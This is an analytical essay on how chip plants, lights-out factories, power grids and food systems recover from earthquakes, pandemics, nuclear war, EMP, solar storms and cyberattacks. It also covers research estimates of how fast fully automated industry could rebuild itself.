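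Renesas first aimed to restart part of the plant in July. In April, Renesas (2011) said more than 2,000 support workers from outside the group were helping to bring that date forward. According to Columbia Business School, customers such as Toyota sent hundreds of people to repair cracked walls and disabled machinery, and even some competitors helped. Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* reports that the helpers slept in dormitories on the site, at times without running water, and had the equipment back in place within 20 days.

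Getting the machines to make good chips took longer. Renesas began test runs on 23 April, six weeks after the earthquake, and resumed mass production on the two wafer lines on 1 and 6 June, about twelve weeks after it. In September, the plant reached 90% of its original capacity. Renesas expected its total shipments to return to normal by the end of that month, but only with chips from its other factories and outside manufacturers.

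The number of operators a plant normally needs is therefore a poor guide to how many people it needs after a disaster. If 2,000 helpers stayed for 40 days each, they did 80,000 days of work. A crew of 20 working every day would need eleven years to do the same. Much of this work was plumbing, wiring, lifting and levelling, which the plant's own machines could not do.

Olcott and Oliver (2014), in *Social Capital, Sense-Making and Recovery from Disaster*, asked why so much help came so quickly. They interviewed 16 senior people at five affected companies during the recovery. The companies lent people and shared resources without waiting for contracts to protect their trade secrets, partly because they had worked together for years and expected to do so again. Self-interest also played a part, since three of the other four firms were major customers of Renesas and two were major shareholders.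 University of Edinburgh's *Businesses hit by disaster can learn from Japan quake response* (2014), a summary of the study, adds that constant updates let many strangers work in parallel. One company had up to 2,500 outside helpers on site at a time.

Help of this kind needs undamaged firms to send it and a site people can enter. Hitachi Chemical, another of the five companies, abandoned a plant because of the risk of radioactive contamination from the damaged Fukushima nuclear power station. After a nuclear war, many plants could face the same risk, and the firms that might have sent helpers would need them at their own plants.

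The delay at Naka also held up carmakers. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) reports that Toyota took three months to return to its earlier level of production. After the fire at its valve supplier in 1997, Toyota had needed little more than a week, because dozens of workshops could make the valve on ordinary machine tools, which cannot make microcontrollers. Toyota also dealt directly only with its main suppliers, and Renesas was further down the chain. Olcott and Oliver report that carmakers struggled for a month to learn what had happened to such suppliers. Matsuo, who had advised Renesas until 2010, concluded that Toyota needed direct control over the supply of key parts.

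Renesas could move some production because it had already prepared other plants, including ones in Singapore and Taiwan, to make the same chips. Automation may make such transfers easier when a process exists as software and another plant has identical machines, but that plant has to exist before the disaster.

### When less is broken

Chip plants do not always take months to recover. In 2021, Naka had another earthquake and a fire within five weeks of each other, and chip plants elsewhere have stopped for other reasons.

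| Plant and shock | Main problem | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Naka, earthquake, March 2011 | Machines thrown about, pipes and walls damaged | Mass production after 12 weeks, 90% of capacity after about six months |
| Naka, earthquake, February 2021 | Shutdown to look for damage | Full capacity after eight days |
| Naka, fire, March 2021 | Some equipment destroyed | Restart after four weeks, 88% of capacity after ten |
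| Samsung, Austin, freeze, February 2021 | Loss of power | Nearly normal output after about six weeks |
| TSMC, Taiwan, earthquake, April 2024 | Machines stopped, few badly damaged | Most machines back within ten hours, all within three days |

The two earthquakes at Naka show how much recovery time depends on the damage. Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation* reports that in 2021 the plant was back at full capacity by 21 February, eight days after an earthquake that shook it much less than the one in 2011. The fire of 19 March damaged only part of one building, but recovery depended on buying replacement equipment from manufacturers that the fire had not affected. SemiMedia's *Renesas Naka factory’s capacity has recovered to 88% of pre-fire level* (2021) reports that the plant had reached that level at the end of May.

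The Texas freeze is the clearest case of a plant stopping because of something outside it. In February 2021, extreme cold brought the state's power grid close to collapse, and the local utility cut power to the chip plants in Austin. The outage lasted only days, but without power a chip plant cannot keep its air clean or its temperature steady. Wafers spoil halfway through the process, and engineers then have to check and recalibrate the machines. Samsung therefore needed about six weeks to return to nearly normal operation, and the German chipmaker Infineon did not expect its Austin plant to do so until June. A less automated factory, such as a sewing workshop, could have reopened the morning after power returned.

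In Taiwan, a strong earthquake did far less harm. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said it had over 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. Its plants had kept their power, its most valuable machines were unharmed, and thousands of engineers were close by. A highly automated plant can therefore restart before the surrounding town has cleared the rubble, as long as it still has electricity and people to check the machines. The recoveries at Naka in 2011 and in Austin show that a plant quickly loses this advantage when its equipment or power supply fails.

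### What lights-out factories still leave to people

None of these chip plants ran without staff, though companies have wanted unstaffed factories for decades. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) describes how General Motors tried to build one in Saginaw, Michigan, in the 1980s. The robots could not tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, and the company eventually shut the factory.

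Machines have improved a great deal since then. At Amberg in Germany, Siemens makes about 1,500 variants of machine controllers, using robot arms to weld, cut, assemble and inspect. The factory produces around 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers, who monitor and control production from computers. At another Siemens plant, in Erlangen, driverless trolleys carry goods between stations where people and robots work side by side. The Economist expects workers to remain essential for now.

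The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi goes further, saying that its factory in Beijing's Changping district has fully automated its key processes and runs around the clock. The factory assembles phones using chips, screens and cameras from other companies. FANUC's nearly automatic motor lines also depend on machines that people help assemble. Each company has removed people from repeated work on the factory floor, but staff still design new products, deal with unusual faults and keep the plant supplied.

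Amberg's record suggests that automation makes a plant less vulnerable to general staff shortages but more vulnerable to losing key workers. A pandemic that kept half its staff at home might barely affect a normal day's output. But each worker looks after roughly 20 times as much production as in 1989, so losing the few who can rebuild a failed line would reduce output far more than it would have then. Other factories would also be affected, because the plant makes the controllers that run automated machines.

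Newer robots may be better at adapting to a shock than those at Saginaw. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn used robots to fit the "home" button to older iPhones, and later reprogrammed them to install microchips. Robots like these could switch to whatever a recovering industry needed most, within the limits of their arms and grippers. The Economist also suggests that cheaper and more versatile robots could let firms replace one large plant with several small ones, so that losing one would matter less.

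No published study appears to have followed a lights-out factory through a major disaster. The chip plants are the best substitute, but they are in some ways too pessimistic a guide, because a machine-tool shop can tolerate dust and a slightly uneven floor that would ruin a wafer.

### Whether shocks speed up automation

A disaster may also change how much industry automates afterwards. In *Pandemics and Automation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) examined robot purchases in 18 industries in 40 countries after SARS in 2003, H1N1 swine flu in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. Four years after a pandemic, firms had installed about 0.7 more robots per 1,000 employees than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly 20%. The effect was almost zero in the first year and was statistically significant only for severe pandemics.

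The evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. Of the four outbreaks, only H1N1 reached most of the sample, and it coincided with the global financial crisis. The countries listed for Ebola are Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States, which together had only a handful of cases, so few that they are unlikely to have led firms to buy robots. When Saadi Sedik and Yoo left out H1N1, the estimated effect was similar in size but much less certain. They also found that countries with more H1N1 cases or deaths installed more robots, which is harder to attribute to the financial crisis.

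Recessions alone may have this effect. Saadi Sedik and Yoo cite Jaimovich and Siu's finding that essentially all the recent loss of routine jobs in the United States happened during downturns. Hershbein and Kahn likewise found that the financial crisis accelerated the shift away from routine work. Stopping a line to install robots loses sales when orders are plentiful, but in a slump the line may already be idle. A firm that has already laid off its packers can also buy a packing machine instead of rehiring them.

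During COVID-19, robot installations surged and then levelled off, according to The Economist. The pandemic's effect looks more like a one-off push than a lasting acceleration, though low interest rates and strong demand for goods probably also contributed to the surge.

Workers may recover more slowly than production in such cases. In a study of 66 economies, Saadi Sedik and Yoo found that income inequality rose more after pandemics in countries where industry already used many robots or was adding them quickly. Those countries differ from others in many ways, so robots may not be the cause. But if they are, factories could recover partly by not rehiring some of their former workers.

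### What gets rebuilt

A disaster can make automation worthwhile by destroying the machines a factory already owns. Suppose a factory makes shirts for $10 each on sewing machines it paid for long ago. A new automated line would cut the running cost to $6 a shirt but add $5 for the equipment, so at $11 it isn't worth buying. If an earthquake destroys the old machines, replacing them adds $2 a shirt, which raises the cost of the manual line to $12 and makes the automated one cheaper.

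A pandemic could lead the owner to automate even if it damaged no equipment. If a shortage of workers raised the old line's running cost to $12 a shirt and the automated line's to $6.50, the automated line would be 50 cents a shirt cheaper overall. The owner would still need to find someone to sell, install and maintain it.

A global shock, unlike the ones in the data, could also hit the factories that make the equipment. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, landowners could buy tractors from factories outside the flooded area. In the shirt example, if the earthquake had also hit the robot makers, the equipment might cost $7 a shirt instead of $5. The automated line would then cost $13 a shirt, and the owner would go back to sewing machines.

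Rebuilding after a shock could greatly raise or lower the automated share of an industry's capacity. Suppose machines run 30% of capacity, a shock destroys half of both the automated and the manual capacity, and firms rebuild all that was lost. If they automate 80% of what they rebuild, the automated share rises to 55%. If robots are so scarce that firms can automate only 10% of it, the share falls to 20%. Firms in a hurry might choose manual lines even when they could order robots, because people can start sewing next week and the robots may take a year to arrive.

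## Which shocks damage people more and which damage machines more

Whether workers or robots are scarcer after a disaster depends largely on the kind of disaster. A shock that at first harms only one of them soon harms the other, because power stations need staff and people need industry to grow and deliver their food. Engineers and risk researchers have mostly studied these shocks one at a time, in the United States, and with more attention to the power grid than to factories.

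### Extreme pandemics

*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) considers a pandemic deadly enough to keep people from work through fear as well as illness. Fear of infection was largely why Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% during the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, even though far fewer people caught Ebola than later caught COVID-19.

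The study estimated that about 27 million Americans would have to keep working on site for the first three months to supply necessities such as food, water and power, and that they would need about 33 million high-grade respirators. National, military and hospital stockpiles hold around 1.5 million. Collecting every suitable respirator from manufacturers, shops and private workplaces would raise the total to 7.1 million, about a fifth of the need. These figures are very uncertain, but the top of the range for supply (12 million) is below the bottom of the range for need (16 million). Automation would reduce the shortfall, since a production line run by 20 people needs far fewer respirators than one run by 70.

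Control rooms are vulnerable to infectious disease because few people can run them and those people work close together. Mulhall and colleagues warn that if one infection sends a whole shift into quarantine, a power company could run out of operators in a few weeks. Suppose a control room has five crews and needs at least three. If each crew works for five weeks on average before an infection and then spends two weeks in quarantine, the control room will have too few crews about 14% of the time. A sixth crew would reduce that to 6%. If operators die, their positions stay empty until replacements finish training.

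Power companies can protect their crews by isolating them. A 2020 brief from the Electric Power Research Institute, which works closely with American utilities, describes plants that had planned to isolate crews after losing, for example, 40% of their control-room operators. During COVID-19, some plants acted much sooner. They typically housed two shifts in hotels or camping trailers for 14 days while two more waited at home. Repairs were harder to protect. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that utilities had curtailed or suspended their agreements to send one another repair crews.

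With no staff at all, the grid would probably fail within a day or so. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, Una gives rough estimates based on months she spent in power-station control rooms. Many coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours because nobody would answer alarms. Gas pipelines would keep pressure for one to three days, nuclear plants might run for up to a week, and hydroelectric plants could run for days or weeks. But the early failures would unbalance the grid, so Una expected most of the United States and Canada to be dark within 24 hours. Coal supplied half of American electricity when Una wrote, and now supplies less than a fifth. The grid might therefore last a little longer today, though the gas plants that replaced much of the coal depend on pipelines that also need people.

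A thinly staffed grid could run for much longer. Una expected that operators with enough warning would split the grid into islands, so that one failed plant did not bring down others, and would cut off districts that didn't need power. Coal plants could make their usual 45 to 60 days of fuel last six months or more by running at lower output. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling, which brings hundreds of specialists together in a small space.

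In a pandemic that left utilities short of staff but still working, a lights-out factory could keep producing while a sewing workshop stood half empty. But if the grid lost all its operators, the factory would stop almost as soon as the workshop did.

### Nuclear war and the loss of sunlight

A nuclear attack on cities destroys people and machines together. In Clark's 1958 scenario for RAND, industry suffered proportionally greater losses than the population. Many people could also leave if they had a few days' warning, but a steelworks can't be moved in that time. Much American manufacturing has since moved out of the largest cities, which would probably narrow the gap between industrial and human losses.

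Fallout, by contrast, is much worse for people than for machines. Without treatment, a radiation dose of about four grays kills roughly half the people who receive it, while ordinary electronics can often tolerate about ten times as much. An automated plant outside the blast area could keep running while its staff sheltered for weeks, if it had power and nothing broke.

After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could kill more people than the explosions. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years because there is no rain there to wash it out. In 2022, Xia and colleagues simulated the effects on crops, livestock and fisheries, and estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion. In the simulation of the larger war, crop calories fell by about 90% within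 three or four years. *Catastrophic risks to food*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), also puts the possible loss of food production at up to about 90%. These estimates depend on how much soot the fires would lift, which nobody can test at full scale, and the death tolls assume that countries stop trading food.

Machines do not need crops, but a loss of sunlight would reduce the output of solar panels. Solar panels supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity in 2024, so the direct effect on industry would be small today. However, an automated industry that got 60% of its electricity from solar panels would lose about 30% of its total supply if sunlight halved. The colder climate would also bring less rain, which would eventually reduce hydropower.

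### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which does little direct harm to people on the ground. The first part of the pulse rises within billionths of a second and creates high voltages in cables, which can carry them into electronic equipment. A later, slower part lasts from a second to several minutes, drives currents through long power lines and can overheat transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. One explosion at an altitude of 200 km could affect an area about the size of the contiguous United States, though the field weakens away from the centre.

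Experts disagree about how long the resulting blackout would last. The US Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2001 to study the threat. In 2017, its chairman, William Graham, warned that even a weapon of 10 to 20 kilotons, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could endanger unprotected systems. In written testimony that year, Graham and the Commission's chief of staff, Peter Pry, said losing the grid could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year through starvation, disease and societal collapse.

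EPRI reached a much milder conclusion in 2019, after a three-year project with 63 American utilities. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI found that an electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a wide area and black out a region, but would not cause a national blackout lasting months or years. It expected very little damage to large transformers.

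*EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) describes EPRI's tests of the electronics that protect power lines. Researchers injected voltages into the equipment through its cables and separately exposed it to strong electromagnetic fields. The equipment withstood the fields better than expected but failed at lower injected voltages than expected. In simulations, cables also picked up higher voltages than expected. For the slower part of the pulse, the researchers modelled explosions over 11 target locations and found that widespread transformer damage was unlikely.

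The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), from a group convened by the US Air Force's Air University, objected that a government relying on EPRI's conclusions would not put effective protection in place. EPRI expected recovery to resemble that from earlier large blackouts only if utilities had first protected their electronics against the fast pulse, and American rules did not require them to. EPRI had also studied only the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything", as Horton pointed out in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*.

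EPRI's tests are stronger evidence about transformers than the Commission's general warnings. But neither EPRI nor the Commission has shown what would happen to a factory full of robots, where damaged electronics could matter more than damaged transformers. TCL's factory complex in Guangzhou has 32,000 sensors. If a pulse ruined 1% of them and each took two hours to find and replace, 20 technicians could do the work in four eight-hour days. Getting 320 new sensors might take much longer, because every other plant in the region would need them too. The factory building might limit the damage, since EPRI found that a control house enclosed in metal on all six sides protected the equipment inside well.

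### Solar storms and transformers

A severe solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through power lines, much like the slow part of an EMP. It lacks an EMP's fast pulse, so it would not damage factory electronics in the same way. In March 1989, a storm collapsed Quebec's grid and left six million people without power for nine hours. *Space Weather*, part of a US government risk assessment, estimates that a storm of that size occurs about once every 50 years.

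A nine-hour blackout would hardly affect a global recovery. The dispute is over whether a much larger geomagnetic storm would damage transformers. *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012), a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, concluded that the most likely worst case was unstable voltage leading to a blackout. A quick grid collapse might protect transformers, because the storm's currents overheat them mainly while they are in use.

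Kappenman, an engineer who has studied these storms for decades, argues that the danger is far greater. A storm's strength can be measured by how fast the magnetic field changes, in nanoteslas per minute. According to Kappenman, some key equipment has been damaged at 60 to 100, the widespread problems of 1989 generally came at 300 to 500, and past storms have reached 5,000. Resilient Societies (2017), an American advocacy group, counted 2,000 to 2,500 extra-high-voltage transformers in the United States that a severe storm could damage or destroy.

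No geomagnetic storm ten times as strong as the one in 1989 has hit a modern grid, so both sides are extrapolating. Kappenman is right that 1989 was not the worst case, but a storm ten times as strong would not necessarily destroy ten times as many transformers, particularly if the grid collapses before they are damaged.

The difference matters because large transformers now take years to replace. As recently as 2020, buyers waited only months, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2025, the average American wait was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, *Mind the gap*). Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, still had waits of up to 40 months for large units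 in January 2026 (S&P Global, *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand*, 2026). In November 2026, the typical wait was more than two years (Tuddenham, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, 2026).

Much of this wait is time in a queue, so a government could shorten it by putting damaged sites first. Suppose a country buys 100 large transformers a year and a storm destroys 300. If every new transformer went to a damaged site, replacing them would take three years. But RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* reports that American factories met only 20% of US demand for large transformers in 2025. If the country's own factories supplied the same share, they would make 20 a year, and replacing all 300 without imports would take 15 years. A global storm could cause a delay close to this, because exporting countries would want their transformers for themselves.

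Transformers would also make it hard for industry to rebuild itself quickly. Skilled workers wind the coils by hand, according to S&P Global. pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) reports that the specialised equipment for a new transformer factory can take two to four years to obtain, and that the time needed to train engineers also limits expansion. Only one American mill makes the special steel for the cores. A robot factory may need hardly any workers on its floor, but its power supply depends on transformers, whose manufacture is among the less automated in heavy industry.

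Spare transformers may also become scarcer. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates how much equipment the American grid will need and how much manufacturers will be able to make with the materials available. If electricity demand grows quickly, the country will be more than 28% short of transformers and other connecting equipment by 2030, with copper running short first. Tuddenham reports that data centres could account for up to two thirds of the shortfall.

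A country that can repair its own equipment is better placed to recover. The war in Ukraine has reportedly destroyed 7,000 transformers, and Hitachi Energy's chief executive told S&P Global that Ukrainians are good at repairing and making their own. But they have done this with help from abroad, which might not be available after a global storm.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack can stop production without breaking any machines. In September 2025, Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems to contain an attack, and its British car plants stood idle for about five weeks, although the workers were healthy and the robots still worked. EPRI's pandemic brief mentions a smaller case at a gas compressor station hit by ransomware (software that locks computers until the owner pays). The owners had to restore the station's control systems completely before it could run again.

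When a cyberattack disrupts automated systems, people can sometimes run the equipment by hand. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. After ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, its staff kept many plants going with manual methods, and some retired workers came back to help.

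A more automated plant loses more output when its controls fail because its staff can do less of the work by hand. Suppose manual work can keep up 60% of output at a conventional plant but only 5% at a lights-out one. If an attack disables the controls at both for ten weeks, the conventional plant loses four weeks' worth of output and the lights-out plant loses nine and a half. Keeping manual controls and training people to use them would narrow the gap, but automation normally saves the cost of both.

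After a cyberattack, an automated plant may restart quickly if it has clean copies of its software, since technicians can copy a program to a thousand robots much faster than anyone can train a thousand workers. Recovery would be slower if the attack physically damaged equipment, or if the attacker, perhaps a hostile state or an AI system, kept getting back in.

### When industry stops

All these shocks can cause long power cuts, which would deprive people of much of the industry that feeds them. ALLFED researchers call the extreme case global catastrophic infrastructure loss. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, estimates how crop yields would change if farms could no longer get fertiliser, pesticides or fuel.

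Their work grew out of a thesis, *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), which used a statistical model of maize, rice, soybean and wheat. In the model, yields fell by 10–30% in the first year, while farms still had some industrial inputs, and by 34–43% once these had run out. Later estimates are slightly worse. Mulhall and colleagues give a first-year loss of 15–37%, and ALLFED puts the eventual loss of staple foods at up to 48%. In the thesis, industrialised regions lose the most, and Africa loses less because its farmers already use fewer of these inputs.

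If fuel and electricity fail, getting food to cities without refrigeration or normal processing may be a more urgent problem than a smaller harvest. Mulhall and colleagues report that a year without industry could cause famine even in a major food producer such as the United States. Communications would also fail, making rationing harder to organise. According to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, radio would last longest, and government networks with backup power would last a few days.

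*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) looks at the opposite case, in which all farming fails but industry and the population survive. It considers whether the United States could make enough food without outdoor crops or imports before its stocks ran out. Working factories could therefore be very valuable to people after a loss of sunlight.

### Comparing the shocks

The table includes direct losses and losses that would follow if a shock lasted. Where no study has measured an effect, the entry is based on reasoning or a smaller past case.

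| Shock | People | Machines | Power | Food | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme pandemic | Many deaths and absences; Mulhall and colleagues' scenario | Intact at first; reasoning | Operators could run out in weeks; Mulhall and colleagues | Rice yields down 12% in Liberia; Ebola outbreak | Less mutual repair aid; Daily Herald on COVID-19 |
| Nuclear attack on cities | A third in target areas; Clark's 1958 scenario | Over half in target areas; Clark's scenario | Heavy damage; Cold War models | As for loss of sunlight, if fires lift enough soot; Xia and colleagues | Severe disruption; judgement in Cold War studies |
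| Loss of sunlight | Over five billion deaths in the worst case; Xia and colleagues | Little direct damage; reasoning | Less solar and hydropower; reasoning | Up to about 90% lost; ALLFED | Food trade disrupted; *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Few at first, up to 90% in a year; disputed estimate by Graham and Pry | Electronics damaged over a wide area; Horton's tests | Regional blackout in EPRI's study, longer in the Commission's view | Up to 48% of staples if industry stops worldwide; ALLFED | Communications fail without power; *The consequences of large scale blackouts* |
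| Severe solar storm | Few at first; 1989 storm | Transformer losses disputed; NERC and Kappenman | Hours in 1989, years if many transformers fail; lead times | As for a pulse | As for a pulse |
| Large cyberattack | Few at first; past attacks | Idle but mostly undamaged; Jaguar Land Rover | Six hours in Ukraine; could be longer | As for a pulse, if the outage is global and long | Computer systems down; Jaguar Land Rover |
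| Year-long loss of industry | Famine possible; Mulhall and colleagues | Idle by assumption | None by assumption | Yields down 10–30%, then 34–43%; Mörsdorf | Communications fail; *The consequences of large scale blackouts* |

Machines have the clearest advantage in a pandemic, because they survive intact and need only power, supplies and a small crew to restart. A loss of sunlight could favor machines even more, but if a nuclear war caused it, the bombs would have destroyed many of the machines too. A huge volcanic eruption could dim the sun but leave most factories standing.

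After a shock to electronics or networks, people may return to a tolerable life before automated industry recovers. A household can manage with a few hours of electricity a day, and a sewing workshop can work around power cuts, but a chip plant needs uninterrupted power, as Samsung's slow restart after the Texas freeze showed.

That order would reverse if the blackout lasted long enough for people to starve, because replacing a lost population takes much longer than replacing a transformer. Food production would probably be lowest in the second year, once farms had used up their fertiliser and fuel, and a transformer ordered on the day of the storm might not have arrived by then.

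## Forecasts of how fast automated industry could rebuild itself

After a shock that destroys machines, a fully automated industry could recover only as fast as its surviving machines could make new ones. Since 2025, several researchers have estimated that speed. They were studying how fast an economy could grow once AI and robots could do all the work, so their forecasts start with every mine, port and power station intact, and none models a catastrophe.

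The forecasts still bear on recovery. In the growth model for fully automated industry, a doubling time of one year means industry would recover from a 90% loss in 3.3 years. The reliability of that figure depends on how the researchers estimated the doubling time and how many of their assumptions would still hold after the catastrophe.

### Two rough estimates of the first doubling

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides rapid industrial growth into three stages. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a worker's phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and office workers displaced by AI might double the number of people doing manual work. In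 the second stage, robots take over physical work. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as a group of factories could together make everything in them. In the third stage, very small machines build things, and their number might double in weeks or days, as populations of rats and fruit flies can.

The first stage could help survivors. If a pandemic killed the technician who knew how to repair a spindle, an AI system with recordings of the technician's work might guide someone else through the repair, but only where computers and networks still ran. The full tenfold gain would also require firms to reorganise, which is hard to imagine in the first months after a catastrophe.

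Forethought estimated the first doubling time of the second stage in two ways. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital it used. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Having to buy robots to replace the workers would lengthen this time. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might speed them up by another factor of two to four. With these adjustments, the estimate is a year or less.

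The other method estimates how soon a humanoid (human-shaped) robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock as well as the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker spreads the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and that part of the robot's cost would rise tenfold. Corrections like this lengthen the estimate to one to two years, and cheap AI engineering shortens it to about one.

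Both methods rely heavily on judgement. The note's main text gives a doubling time of around a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Repairing a 90% loss would take about ten years with a doubling time of three years, compared with just over three years if the doubling time were one year.

Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. A recovering industry would gain little from this at first, because experience curves relate falling costs to the total number of units ever made, and rebuilding adds only modestly to that total. For example, if an industry had made 10 million robots and lost 4 million of them, replacing those would raise the total by 40%, or about half a doubling.

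### An economy that makes itself

Dividing manufacturing's output by its capital lumps steel, motors and factory roofs together. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, separates them with input–output tables, which Cold War planners also used. Binder combines these tables with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

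QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains the calculation. One table, A, lists how much of each good every activity uses in a year, and another, B, lists how much it has produced by the start of the next. If x is the list of levels at which the economy runs each activity, the growth factor is the largest number α for which

xB ≥ αxA

In other words, the economy must make at least α times as much of every good as it uses up. For example, suppose an economy has only steel and machines, the machines wear out within a year, and production follows these recipes.

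| To make | Steel used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes of steel | 1 tonne | 2 |
| 10 machines | 8 tonnes | 1 |

The economy starts with 100 tonnes of steel and 50 machines. It uses 20 tonnes and 40 machines to make 200 tonnes of steel, and the other 80 tonnes and 10 machines to make 100 machines. Both stocks have doubled, so α is 2, and the economy can repeat this every year. No other mix could grow faster for long, because either steel or machines would run short.

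A shock that destroyed 80% of both the steel and the machines would leave 20 tonnes of steel and 10 machines. The economy would pass its old level in the third year. If the shock destroyed 80% of the machines but no steel, the economy would recover sooner, because it could make mostly machines at first. It could have 95 tonnes of steel and 40 machines after one year, and would pass its old level in the second year. If the shock destroyed every machine, the economy would never recover, because new machines can only be made with existing ones.

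Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies the same method to about 400 American industries, using tables for 2017. Since real machines last for years, he adds records of each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. The series estimates that if labour were free and plants ran as they do now, industry would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

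Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. With a limited workforce, there is little point in building many more factories.

### What would slow the doubling

Binder tested how much the result depends on free labour and instant construction. The table adds the complications one after another. Its last column applies the formula for a fully automated economy to a shock that destroys 90% of everything.

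| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time to repair a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 3.8 years |
| Plants run around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| Mining needs twice the capital, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 3.9 years |
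| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 7.2 years |

In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000. If it earns $30 an hour, day and night, it pays for itself in six weeks, so the need for robots hardly slows growth. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the economy would double in just over two years with plants running as they do now. Binder does not consider this a significant change. That is fair when judging whether growth would be explosive, but these higher requirements would lengthen the time needed to repair any given loss by more than half.

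Poorer ore would slow growth less. As miners exhaust the best deposits of copper, nickel, lead and zinc, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that each tonne might need two to three times as much mining equipment, which would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a harder limit, because growing the economy to four times its present size would use nearly all that remains. But a recovery only has to rebuild what existed before. Binder estimates that building the world's present capital stock took about 500 billion barrels and that about 1,500 billion remain. Rebuilding half of it would therefore take around 250 billion, if someone could still pump and refine the oil. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

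Delays in construction have a larger effect because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. If q is the amount of new capital that each unit of capital makes in a year, and new capital starts work τ years after its makers use the materials, the growth rate r satisfies

r = q × e^(−rτ)

With q at 0.8 and no delay, capital doubles in about 10 months. A six-month delay lengthens this to 14 months, and a two-year delay to 22 months. Binder's main case assumes a delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months is possible for a building, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

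The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out waiting lists for transformers and turbines because they reflect queues rather than the time needed to build the equipment. This makes sense for an economy that has had time to expand its transformer factories. But in the first years after a solar storm burned out hundreds of transformers, the queue would be the main problem.

Consumption could slow growth as much as all the physical limits combined. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He thinks competition would push countries and companies to reinvest more than that. After a catastrophe, however, feeding and housing survivors would leave less output to reinvest.

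### Whether chips would hold everything back

Readers of the series questioned its treatment of semiconductors. One argued that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck, because even enormous spending might not quickly expand such a complex industry. This reader thought the bottleneck could appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another suggested that the problem might apply only to the most advanced chips, since production of older kinds is easier to expand.

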